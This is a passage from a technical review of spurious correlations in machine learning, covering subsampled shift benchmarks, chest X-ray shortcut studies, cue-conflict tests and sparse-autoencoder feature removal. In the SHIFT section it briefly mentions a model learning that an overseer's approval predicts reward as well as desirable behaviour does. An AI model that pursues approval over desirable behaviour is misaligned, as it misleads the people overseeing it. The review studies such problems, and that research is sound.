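To illustrate the third assumption, suppose S and Z are binary, and S is positive for 80% of records with Z=1 and 20% of records with Z=0. If some inputs make Z=1 certain and others make Z=0 certain, P(S=1|x) ranges from 20% to 80%, which are the two entries in the table. If no input makes either value of Z more than 90% likely, the range is only 26% to 74%, and a table with those entries fits as well as the true one. Prashant and colleagues add a penalty that favours the narrower table, which is correct only when η is 1. Otherwise, the error in P(z|x) is at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1). The method also doesn't label the groups it recovers, so it could separate men from women without identifying which group is which.

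Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, provided each new input adds enough information about Z. But inputs that informative would usually identify Z for almost every record. An ordinary model could then infer Z, and correcting P(z|x) would change little.

The second stage trains a mixture of experts, a network with a separate final layer for each value of Z. Each expert estimates P(Y|x,z), and the mixture weights them by P(z|x). When P(Z) changes, only the weights need correcting:

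P_test(z | x) = P_train(z | x) × w_z / Σ_z′ [P_train(z′ | x) × w_z′], where w_z = P_test(z) / P_train(z)

Lipton and colleagues' technique for label shift estimates the ratios from a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It assumes that each value of Z still produces the same mix of inputs, so a change in how often the model infers each value reveals the change in P(Z). If the share of records with Z=1 rises from 5% to 95%, the correction multiplies the odds of Z=1 by 361, which raises a 10% probability that a record has Z=1 to about 98%.

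In a simulation, P(Z) for the three values of Z shifted from 15%, 35% and 50% to 70%, 20% and 10%. The method's accuracy was 0.896, compared with 0.484 for ERM and 0.523 for the next-best method. The researchers also built shifts from US census survey data by varying the mix of groups, which changes P(Z) but not P(X,Y|Z). In the first three tasks below, the minority group's share rose from 5% to 95%. In the last two, Puerto Rico's share rose from at most 20% in any training source to 90%.

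| Prediction | Confounder | Substitute for Z | ERM | Best other method | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Real proxies | 0.670 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Public health insurance | Age | Synthetic proxy, 80% accurate | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | Synthetic proxy, 95% accurate | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.658 |
| Income | State | Three sources | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
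| Same address a year ago | State | Three sources | 0.755 | 0.751 | 0.758 |

For employment and address, the accuracy gains over the best alternative are within the variation between runs. The employment result is clearer by AUROC (0.718 against 0.671), but the insurance result is not (0.742 against 0.736).

The largest gain came with a proxy that the researchers generated from Z, which guarantees that the first assumption holds. Only the employment task has real proxies, which are public insurance and independent living. Insurance probably depends on education and occupation even among people with the same disability status, so the assumption is doubtful for this task. The method still beat ERM by about 4 points.

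GroupDRO, IRM and VREx received the true Z during training and still did worse on most tasks. They train a single predictor to work everywhere, but a predictor that changes with Z does better on these tasks. Prashant and colleagues chose Puerto Rico and South Dakota for the income task because the accuracy gaps with California were largest there, a choice that favours a method with several predictors.

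### Why correcting P(Z) doesn't correct P(Y|Z)

The earlier worked example, with the test result G and the 95% accurate proxy as inputs, shows what happens to this method when the link between Z and the label reverses.

Suppose the method recovers P(z|x) perfectly. Since P(Z) hasn't changed, both ratios are 1 and the correction does nothing. The experts still apply the training prevalences, and averaging them gives

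Σ_z P_train(z | x) × P_train(Y | x, z) = P_train(Y | x)

which is the predictor that ERM aims for. Accuracy falls from 77% to 23%, exactly as it does for ERM.

A correction for the four combinations of Y and Z would handle both kinds of shift, because subsampling preserves P(X|Y,Z):

P_test(y, z | x) ∝ P_train(y, z | x) × P_test(y, z) / P_train(y, z)

In the worked example, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate these ratios. G and the proxy agree in 63.5% of training records but only 36.5% of test records, which reveals the reversal. Correcting for it brings the model back to 77% accuracy. This works only if the inputs distinguish all four combinations, which is a much stronger requirement than distinguishing the values of Z. Prashant and colleagues have no reason to attempt this estimate, since they assume that P(Y|Z) is fixed.

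### Does hidden confounding explain why ordinary models do well?

Reddy and colleagues try to explain why ordinary models often match specialized ones in new environments, and why models given every available variable often beat models given only the causes of the label. They attribute both findings to shifts in a hidden confounder U. They argue that if U changes between environments, a model should learn relationships specific to each environment, and methods that enforce invariance discard useful information.

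Their analysis splits up the information that a prediction Ŷ gives about Y. Writing φ for the model's internal representation of the inputs and E for the environment,

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ) + I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)

The first term is the information the representation gives about the label within an environment, and the second is the information the final prediction does not use. The identity is correct, but Reddy and colleagues then argue that the last two terms cancel under hidden confounding. That step relies on two inequalities that, as shown earlier, can both hold only when both differences are zero. The weaker argument that removing information about the environment can also remove information about the label still holds without that step.

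Reddy and colleagues' main evidence comes from eight tabular datasets with natural shifts, such as food stamp receipt in different US states, where nobody controlled which probability changed. They estimated the changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), found all four to be non-zero, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. Other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, different eligibility rules can change P(Y|X) between states even if they have no effect on household attributes. The estimates for P(Y|X) are also unreliable, since seven of the eight exceed the one-bit limit for a yes-or-no label.

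The average accuracies in the preprint are:

| Method | Familiar environments | New environments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22% | 77.00% | 8.22 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.64% | 73.29% | 10.35 |
| GroupDRO | 78.40% | 72.28% | 6.12 |
| IRM | 71.17% | 64.89% | 6.28 |
| VREx | 59.74% | 63.06% | −3.32 |

The specialized methods were less accurate in both familiar and new environments, but their accuracy fell less between the two. Poor fitting would explain this at least as well as hidden confounding. The figures average over five random parameter settings, which may put methods that depend on a well-chosen penalty at a disadvantage. In *When Shifts Happen*, slides for the same work by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, a table lists accuracy in new environments as 80.89% for the neural network and 79.64% for GroupDRO. This gap is much smaller than the preprint's scores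 in familiar environments would suggest.

XGBoost's lead also has other possible explanations. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that others have attributed the success of boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, to variance reduction, feature selection and the handling of missing variables.

Adding non-causal variables helped in Reddy and colleagues' simulation, where only P(U) changed. In the real datasets, using all variables instead of only the arguable causes lowered accuracy in new environments for three of the five methods. When P(Y|Z) changes, a better proxy can do serious harm, as in the worked example.

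### What training data cannot reveal

No method can detect from the training data that a correlation will fail unless the data include a record of Z, a proxy known to measure Z, or variation between environments. Otherwise, a situation where the correlation will hold and one where it will fail can produce identical training data.

In both situations, half the records are positive, and the model has two inputs: G, which matches the label Y 75% of the time, and s, which matches it 77% of the time. In the first situation, s is another medical test, and its errors are unrelated to those of G. In the second, s is the 95% accurate proxy from the worked example, and it matches the label only because of how the records were sampled. G, s and Y have the same joint distribution in both, so any training method will learn the same model. A model that follows s when the two inputs disagree is 77% accurate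 wherever the medical test is used, but 23% accurate if s is the proxy and the correlation reverses.

Extra information can distinguish the two situations. If the records included Z, s would provide no further information about the label within each group. In a second environment with prevalences of 70% and 30%, the proxy would match the label only 68% of the time, while G would still match it 75% of the time. Among records with the same label, a separate proxy S would correlate with s but not with G. The researcher would still have to know that S measures a confounder and not some aspect of the disease. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a single proxy cannot in general identify a hidden confounder, so they need their further assumptions.

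Random assignment avoids the problem in clinical trials because it breaks the links between treatment and other factors, including unmeasured ones (*Inverse Confounding Analysis*, 2026). Stratification and similar adjustments to observational data work only for recorded factors.

Unlabelled test data help less than the earlier correction might suggest. A fall in the agreement between G and s from 63.5% to 36.5% shows that something has changed, but the agreement would fall just as far if s had stayed reliable and G had reversed. A researcher who didn't already know which input was the proxy therefore couldn't tell which one to stop trusting.

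## Confounded training sets as tests of what a network has learned

When two cues match the label equally well in training, a network can fit the data using either one. Researchers can find out which it uses with a cue-conflict test, which consists of examples where the cues disagree. For example, if a classifier has seen only male professors and female nurses, its answer for a male nurse shows whether it relies more on gender or on descriptions of work. Subsampling suits this test well because researchers can test the network on the records they dropped from the training set.

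### Partial and complete correlation

Suppose a researcher selects 1,000 biographies, half of them of professors and half of nurses. Under partial correlation, some counterexamples remain:

| Partial | Professor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 450 | 50 |
| Woman | 50 | 450 |

Under complete correlation, none do:

| Complete | Professor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 500 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 500 |

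In the partial set, a classifier that labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse gets 100 biographies wrong. One that recognizes descriptions of academic work and nursing could get all 1,000 right, and so fit the data better. But counterexamples only show which cue predicts the label better, and that may not be the cue the researcher wanted the network to learn. If the descriptions identified the profession only 75% of the time, gender would be the better predictor, at 90%.

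In the complete set, both classifiers could be right every time, because the two cells where they would disagree are empty. Collecting more biographies in the same way would leave those cells empty. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, express this in terms of a network's parameters. If colour and shape always match in the training images, every parameter setting that classifies by colour or by shape has zero loss on those images, even though no setting can classify every combination of colour and shape correctly by both.

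A complete correlation also makes the confounder a perfect predictor of the label in training. In medical data, the intended cue rarely predicts the label perfectly, so the test usually favors the confounder.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Zech and colleagues created an early example of partial correlation by building cohorts that varied how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals. Even in the two most extreme cohorts, the low-prevalence hospital had 10 patients with pneumonia. The researchers also matched the pneumonia rates of men and women within every cohort so that sex could not become a second shortcut.

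The AUROC on new patients from the two hospitals was 0.849 when nearly all the cases came from the NIH and 0.899 when nearly all came from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give about 0.76 in either cohort, so the networks must also have used signs of disease. Their scores are close to what full use of both cues would produce. A network that ranked patients within each hospital as well as the model trained on all the data did, and ranked every image from the high-prevalence hospital above every image from the other, would score 0.87 with the cases at the NIH and 0.90 with them at Mount Sinai.

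Using both cues is the right solution for patients from these two hospitals, so the result doesn't show a preference for the wrong cue. A cue-conflict test would use pneumonia patients from the low-prevalence hospital and patients without pneumonia from the high-prevalence one. The Indiana images that Zech and colleagues used as an external test don't meet this condition, because they come from neither hospital.

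### Diagnoses that match a patient attribute exactly

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, went further and made the correlation complete. They selected training X-rays so that the diagnosis always matched one patient attribute, such as sex or being over a certain age, then tested on patients in whom the two were unrelated. For comparison, they trained a second network on a similar number of X-rays without the correlation. They used 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital centre, and repeated the experiment on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. These are the AUROCs when the attribute was sex:

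| Dataset | Diagnosis | Identifying sex from the X-ray | Diagnosis, uncorrelated training | Diagnosis, correlated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | Heart failure | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

A network that predicted only sex would score about 0.50 on these test sets, so the MIMIC-CXR network had learned little else. The other two had learned something about the disease, although they could have predicted their training labels from sex alone.

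The two cues weren't equally predictive, however. Networks trained on uncorrelated data could diagnose the disease only moderately well, whereas sex matched every label in the correlated data. Minimizing training loss therefore favors using sex. The experiment shows that networks will find and use such a cue in an X-ray, but not which cue they would use if both were equally predictive.

Subsampling changes which patients are in the training set, which makes it hard to compare different degrees of correlation. Jabbour and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they kept the patients the same and blurred the images slightly, by an amount that depended on the diagnosis. Training on these images significantly worsened diagnosis when a network could identify the blur with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.85, but not when the AUROC was only 0.73. So a cue that is perfectly correlated with the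 label can do little harm if the network has trouble detecting it.

To remedy this, they first trained the network on pneumonia, in data where the label had no correlation with the attribute. They then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on the correlated heart failure data. When the attribute was age, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. The method requires a related diagnosis that isn't confounded in the same way. In the blurring experiment, its advantage shrank as the correlation between blur and pneumonia grew, and nearly disappeared at the extremes for the two easier blurs.

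*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) also suggests that the harm arises largely while the network is learning features from confounded labels. The paper subsampled two image collections, Camelyon17 and FMoW, to adjust the correlation between an image's label and its source. At full strength, one label came only from one source and the other label only from another. Supervised networks lost more accuracy as the correlation grew. Networks that learned features without labels were less sensitive to it, and self-supervised ones did best under the most extreme shift.

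### Which of several perfect cues does a network use?

Scimeca and colleagues made the cues equally predictive by using rendered images, in which every cue can match the class label perfectly. Their images show simple objects that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, these four cues always vary together. For example, all the images in one class might be small red squares at the same angle. The test set contains every combination, and the researchers score each network's answers four times, once against each cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on each of the other cues.

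A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour. A ResNet, a common type of image network, also used mainly colour but picked up some size, shape and orientation. The order of the cues stayed much the same across ten random initializations. When colour was excluded as a cue, size became dominant.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to the complexity of the cues. They estimated complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could memorize the labels for each cue. The smallest networks had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This measure is partly circular, because it depends on what a ResNet learns easily. The agreement with the other two kinds of network makes the explanation more convincing, but it still rests on only four cues.

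The networks trained on photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age, used ethnicity most and age least, but no cue dominated. Even together, the three cues didn't seem to account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where they all agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect an additional cue that nobody had labelled. This can happen with real data because a researcher can set only known cues against one another.

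### Removing gender from a profession classifier

More recent work uses complete correlation to test interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what a network computes internally. Researchers train a classifier on data in which the intended cue and an unintended one always agree, then see whether someone with the tool can stop the classifier from relying on the unintended one.

This work is modelled on *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

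The tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks the language model's internal activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as female pronouns. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's predictions. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant.
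3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original confounded data.

The first three result columns below are the published accuracies on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the predicted profession matches the person's gender under the training rule, so 50% is ideal. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the profession accuracy on biographies where the cues conflict. It equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points, because every wrong prediction on these biographies matches the person's gender under the training rule.

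| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Conflicting biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Best 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

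The original classifier followed gender in about three quarters of the conflicting biographies. After SHIFT with retraining, it performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts, did less well. Removing individual neurons did even worse, although the researchers used balanced, labelled data to choose them.

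(They also tried choosing 55 SAE features with those labels. The published results are 88.5%, 54.3% and 62.9%. These can't all describe an evenly balanced test set, since one group's accuracy would have to be 105%.)

SHIFT needs no labelled counterexamples, and no one has to name the unintended cue in advance. The person who judges the features supplies the missing information, so they need to know what the classifier is meant to do and recognize a feature that doesn't belong. Gender features are fairly easy to recognize. Marks and colleagues are also interested in a harder case, in which a model learns from human feedback and an overseer's approval predicts the training reward as well as desirable behaviour does. The biography experiment doesn't show whether people could tell approval from desirable behaviour by inspecting features. The SAEs also leave 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's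 activity unexplained, and a person can't inspect a cue in that part.

Later studies have improved on the original results using the same test. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with specialized ones designed to capture rarer concepts, and reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which finds the important features with a sparse linear method. On three language models, its profession accuracy was similar to SHIFT's or slightly better, and its predictions were nearly unrelated to gender. It also used fewer features and took much less time, especially on large models. These advances are useful, but gender in biographies is now a familiar target, so success on it is weak evidence that a method can find a cue nobody suspects.

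### From a test of classifiers to a score for autoencoders

If a good SAE makes it possible to remove gender, then the amount of improvement might measure how good the SAE is. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a score on this basis:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on balanced test data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that removing features worked as well as training on balanced data. By this formula, the original SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

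A language model replaced the person who judged the features, which automated the procedure. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, so a faster version could omit the judge. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes the score under the name Spurious Correlation Removal.

Researchers then used the score to compare SAE designs. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained end to end scored notably lower than others that preserved the language model's predictions about equally well. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured the score on four pairs of professions and found that a simple way of combining separately trained SAEs performed poorly.

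In May 2026, Chanin cast doubt on such comparisons in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that found three problems with Spurious Correlation Removal.

The score is noisy. Chanin tested one SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. When the test removed 10 features, the average score was 0.174, and the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 to tell them apart reliably. When it removed 500 features, the average was 0.351 and the necessary difference was 0.086.

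The score can also fall as an SAE trains. With 500 features removed, scores declined over training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 10 removed, they declined for two of four SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. The 2024 paper found that scores rose on average, with most of the gain in the first 20 million tokens. Its training runs were about 200 million tokens long, compared with 1.5 billion in Chanin's main experiment. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Chanin also saw scores fall in runs of 300 million tokens with 500 features removed.

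The most serious problem appeared on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin compared the scores of 35 SAEs with how well each had recovered those features. When the test removed many features, the better SAEs tended to score lower. One possible reason is that any deletion raises the score if it disrupts the unintended cue more than the intended one. Deleting hundreds of features from a poor SAE could do this even if none of them individually corresponds to anything.

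Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who built the artificial data, complain more broadly that tests on real language models are too noisy to tell improved designs apart. In August, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still applied the score to SAEs for language models with some of their weights removed. Its worked example uses a starting accuracy of 95%, from biased data, and a best accuracy of 75%, from unbiased data, which would make the denominator of the formula above negative.

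The audit doesn't overturn the original experiment, in which Marks and colleagues edited a classifier and raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Chanin's criticism applies to ranking SAEs by differences of a few hundredths. The evidence that removing gender improves a given classifier is much better than the evidence that the improvement measures an SAE's quality.

### Language models fine-tuned on filtered reviews

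Other researchers create misleading correlations to study fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a particular task. Several have used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews labeled for whether they mention food, service, noise or ambiance.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) subsampled the reviews to create a partial correlation of 0.72 between mentioning food and the outcome. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 0.85 on the original data and 0.64 with the correlation. Reweighting the training reviews raised the 0.64 only to 0.68. The best method had a language model rewrite reviews as they might have read if the reviewer had said more or less about food. Unlike reweighting, rewriting can produce examples for an empty cell, but it requires knowing which cue to change and changing it without altering the sentiment.

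*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a complete correlation by training only on positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, 4,038 in all. The 4,279 test reviews come from the other two combinations, so ambiance predicts the wrong sentiment in every one. A model that relied only on ambiance would score 0% on this test, and one that guessed would score about 50%. Accuracy well below 50% therefore suggests the model is using the shortcut. On a balanced test set, the shortcut and guessing would both score about 50%.

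The same kind of data can test ways to prevent a shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds a statement of the unwanted pattern to the training prompts, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. The paper claims more generally that instructing a model to misbehave during training makes it behave better afterwards, when the instruction is absent. This resembles backdoor adjustment, where features for the confounder take over weight that would otherwise go to words associated with it. If the prompt already accounts for the pattern, the model may be less likely to learn it as a general rule. Some prompts make similar claims about food or shoe size, and comparing them with the ambiance prompts can help show whether naming the right cue matters.

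### What else could explain a conflict test?

A conflict test shows which cue determines a network's predictions, but the network may still represent the other cue. The biography classifier was right about only 24.5% of the conflicting biographies, but setting 55 features to zero, with no retraining, raised this to 84.5%. The network must already have contained information about profession that was connected to the output but outweighed by gender. Likewise, a classifier whose predictions no longer follow gender may still represent it internally.

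The X-ray experiments may include a cue that networks could detect but didn't use. Jabbour and colleagues' networks could identify pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97, but a correlation between pacemakers and heart failure did not measurably harm diagnosis. This evidence is weak because only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the error bars were wide.

Which cue a network relies on also depends on how easy each cue is to learn, so a researcher can change the result by changing the task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) illustrates this with the same collection of biographies. Its training sets link gender to profession, and its test set completely reverses the link. Words about a person's work predict profession so well that the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender competitive. If the flips are random, they also make gender a less accurate predictor of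 the training labels, so they narrow the gap between the cues without making gender the more accurate one. A network that relies on gender in this test might not do so with clean labels.

Chance can also affect which cues a network learns. Scimeca and colleagues found that the order of cues was stable across initializations, but they trained small image networks from scratch. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that the results of fine-tuning BERT can vary substantially with the initial weights and the order of the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate variation in measures of cognitive bias when language models were fine-tuned on the same data with three random seeds, although averaging over the seeds recovered the main trends in most cases. Repeated runs are particularly important under complete correlation, because two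 runs can produce networks that rely on different cues but have the same loss on the training data and on any validation data with the same correlation.

Finally, the network may be using a third cue that accompanies one of the two under test. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examined four collections of photographs used to measure gender bias. Colours, objects and backgrounds each predicted the pictured person's gender well above chance, and objects were the strongest predictor. If a network's answers differ between photographs of men and women, it could be responding to the objects around them.

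The same problem occurs in medical images. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so it often appears in X-rays labelled with that condition. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains from two collections. The drop is consistent with a network relying on drains, but the remaining untreated cases may also be milder and harder to see.

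Researchers notice some cues only after the experiment. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images. Equalizing pneumonia rates between the hospitals, as in their balanced cohort, would not by itself have removed this difference between Mount Sinai's departments.

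## Whether results on subsampled shifts hold for natural ones

Two hospitals can differ at once in their scanners, their patients and how staff record a diagnosis, whereas subsampling leaves P(X|Y,Z) fixed. A model that performs well under a subsampled shift could still fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner. In the 2021 experiments, most of the performance gap on the Spanish X-rays existed before Zhang and colleagues dropped any records.

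Changes to the inputs alone can greatly lower a model's performance. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests large pretrained models for tabular data on six gut-microbiome datasets. The researchers kept the microbes that best distinguished sick people from healthy ones and altered the rest of the data by removing abundant but uninformative microbes, setting more values to zero, or replacing zeros with false readings. Every alteration lowered performance, and the false readings lowered it most. Extra zeros hurt the pretrained models more than a random forest, an older method based on decision trees, so the type of shift can also affect how models compare.

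Zhang and colleagues concede that their correlations are simple and extreme, but natural correlations can be just as strong when the confounder is the hospital. In the X-ray data that Compton and colleagues use, 9.25% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 0.31% of PadChest images. The odds differ by a factor of 33, the same factor calculated earlier between men and women in the pooled eICU training data after subsampling. It is harder to find natural examples of a correlation that reverses in the test region, as it does in the eICU design.

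### Does failure on a simple shift predict failure on a complex one?

The main argument for subsampled tests is that a known cause makes a failure interpretable, as with the sex offset in eICU. Another is that a method that can't ignore one known variable is unlikely to cope with many unknown ones. The second argument is reasonable if the natural shift includes the same kind of change, at least as strong, and fits the method's assumptions no better. The 2021 design doesn't guarantee these conditions. Its correlations are simple, which should make them easier to handle, but they are also extreme and reverse without warning, which makes them harder. In the earlier worked example, the model given Z follows it at training prevalences of 80% and 20% but not at 70% and 30%, so testing only the stronger correlation would predict a failure that doesn't occur with the weaker one. Subsampling also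 changed the overall death rate in each region, which put IRM at a disadvantage it might not face elsewhere.

How much a failure matters also depends on what people claim for the method. A subsampled region is one possible environment, so failing there refutes a claim that the method protects in every environment. It doesn't show that the method would fail at the next hospital. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary training could work well for a model used only at large American hospitals, even if the model relies on spurious correlations, as long as those correlations are the same at all of them.

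Passing a simple test is limited evidence that a method will handle natural shifts. The methods that beat ERM on the altered eICU records did not consistently beat it on unmodified X-rays, and Zhang and colleagues warn that success on Colored MNIST seems to correlate little with performance on real data.

Their tables show how the eight methods rank on both natural and subsampled X-rays. When the researchers selected models on the training environments, the rank correlation between the unmodified and subsampled results was 0.83 with sex hidden and 0.33 with sex shown, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. IGA and MLDG were the worst two methods on the unmodified data and on both subsampled versions. But when the researchers selected models on the validation environment, IGA was the best method on the subsampled data with sex shown and the second worst on the unmodified data.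 Most of the other differences are within the variation between runs, so these rankings are a poor guide to which method to use.

### A change of government and three years of tweets

The clearest natural reversal of P(Y|Z) is in Canadian parliamentary speeches, from which Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether the speaker was a Liberal or a Conservative. The confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so the correlation between being a Liberal and being in government went from 1 to −1. This change is larger than any they created by subsampling.

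Data from the 36th Parliament alone can't show whether a phrase is typical of Liberals or of whoever is in government. The researchers therefore added members of the 39th Parliament to the training data a few at a time and tested each model on other members of that parliament. With only five added, balancing was the most accurate method, by 5% to 15%. Balancing needs equal numbers of all four combinations of party and status, and five new members can supply at most two of the rarer new combination. It must therefore have trained on at most eight people, which shows how misleading the rest of the data was.

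Backdoor adjustment overtook balancing once the training data included 58 new members, and finished about 1% ahead. Ordinary logistic regression and matching learned most slowly, although logistic regression eventually caught up with balancing.

The ranking partly matched the controlled experiments. Adjustment and balancing were also the two best methods on the subsampled Twitter data, where logistic regression and matching did much worse. However, "sum out", the worst method on Twitter, performed as well as adjustment here. By then the training data contained up to 191 members of the new parliament, so robustness to the old correlation probably mattered less. Strengthening the adjustment by raising v from 1 to 10 made almost no difference, whereas on Twitter it helped a lot. The experiment therefore supports using adjustment or balancing but not the more detailed conclusions about tuning,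 and it covers only one change of government.

Landeiro and Culotta studied a more gradual change in tweets by 520 members of the US Congress. The label was the member's party, and the confounder was whether a tweet mentioned healthcare. They trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on periods from January 2014 to August 2016, with no member in both sets. The correlation between party and topic was between 0.1 lower and 0.4 higher in training than in testing, a much narrower range than in the controlled experiments.

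Even so, the F1 score of logistic regression fell from 0.785 when the correlation stayed the same to 0.64 when it changed by 0.4. Backdoor adjustment did about as well as logistic regression with no shift and about 8 points better at the largest shift. Its advantage therefore held for a natural shift, but the study didn't compare the other methods.

Adjustment still lost about 6 or 7 points. The controlled film-review experiment had larger differences in correlation but smaller losses. The two experiments use different data and scores, but a likely reason for the larger loss is that the language of political tweets also changed over the three years, which subsampling can't reproduce.

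### When data from a second hospital hurts

Compton and colleagues studied a correlation that arises when researchers combine datasets. They used the same four X-ray collections as the 2021 study and nine labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or the presence of any disease. For each pair of hospitals, they trained one model on data from a single hospital and another on data from both, then tested both models at both hospitals. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and label.

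Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though the added data came from a hospital in the test set. When the researchers kept the amount of training data the same, the score fell in 51% of comparisons, so having more data had offset some of the harm.

They attribute the harm to differences in how common a disease is at each hospital. When the disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut. This should improve accuracy on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and reduce it on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons where the score fell.

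Part of the harm may have another explanation. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare makes the disease rarer in the combined training data, so a model may predict it less often everywhere. A lower score alone is therefore not good evidence of a shortcut. The pattern in the 37 comparisons is good evidence, because predicting the disease less often would lower accuracy on sick patients at both hospitals and would not normally help one pair of groups while harming the other.

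The images contain enough information to identify their source. A network that saw only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of an X-ray identified which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time, against 25% by chance. Networks trained to detect disease also learned features that distinguished hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals they had never seen. That doesn't prove that the networks used this information to detect disease, which is why the changes in group accuracy matter.

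Extra data almost always improved results for an enlarged heart but often worsened them for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the hospital when the disease is hard to recognize, and that differences in how hospitals label a disease could also contribute to the difference.

Compton and colleagues dropped records until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This balancing helped, though less reliably than in the controlled DeconDTN benchmark, where downsampling beat ERM on all six datasets. It improved the score in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the balanced model beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing also undid some of the gain in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the data had helped.

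The studies plausibly differ because Compton and colleagues found that balancing helped most when the hospitals' disease rates were far apart, and the DeconDTN benchmark used rates of about 20% and 80%. A benchmark with only strong correlations is likely to overstate how often balancing helps. Some of the failures were also due to lost data. When the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed, the score fell in 16% of tasks instead of 27%.

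Balancing can also fail in a way that the simple proxy in the worked example doesn't capture. Suppose a hazy patch on an X-ray can come from a disease or an old scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, knowing that the scanner is old makes the disease a less likely explanation for the patch. The label and the hospital are then unrelated overall but related once the image is known. If the image only partly reveals the hospital, the predictions of a model trained on balanced data can still depend on how much of that data came from each hospital.

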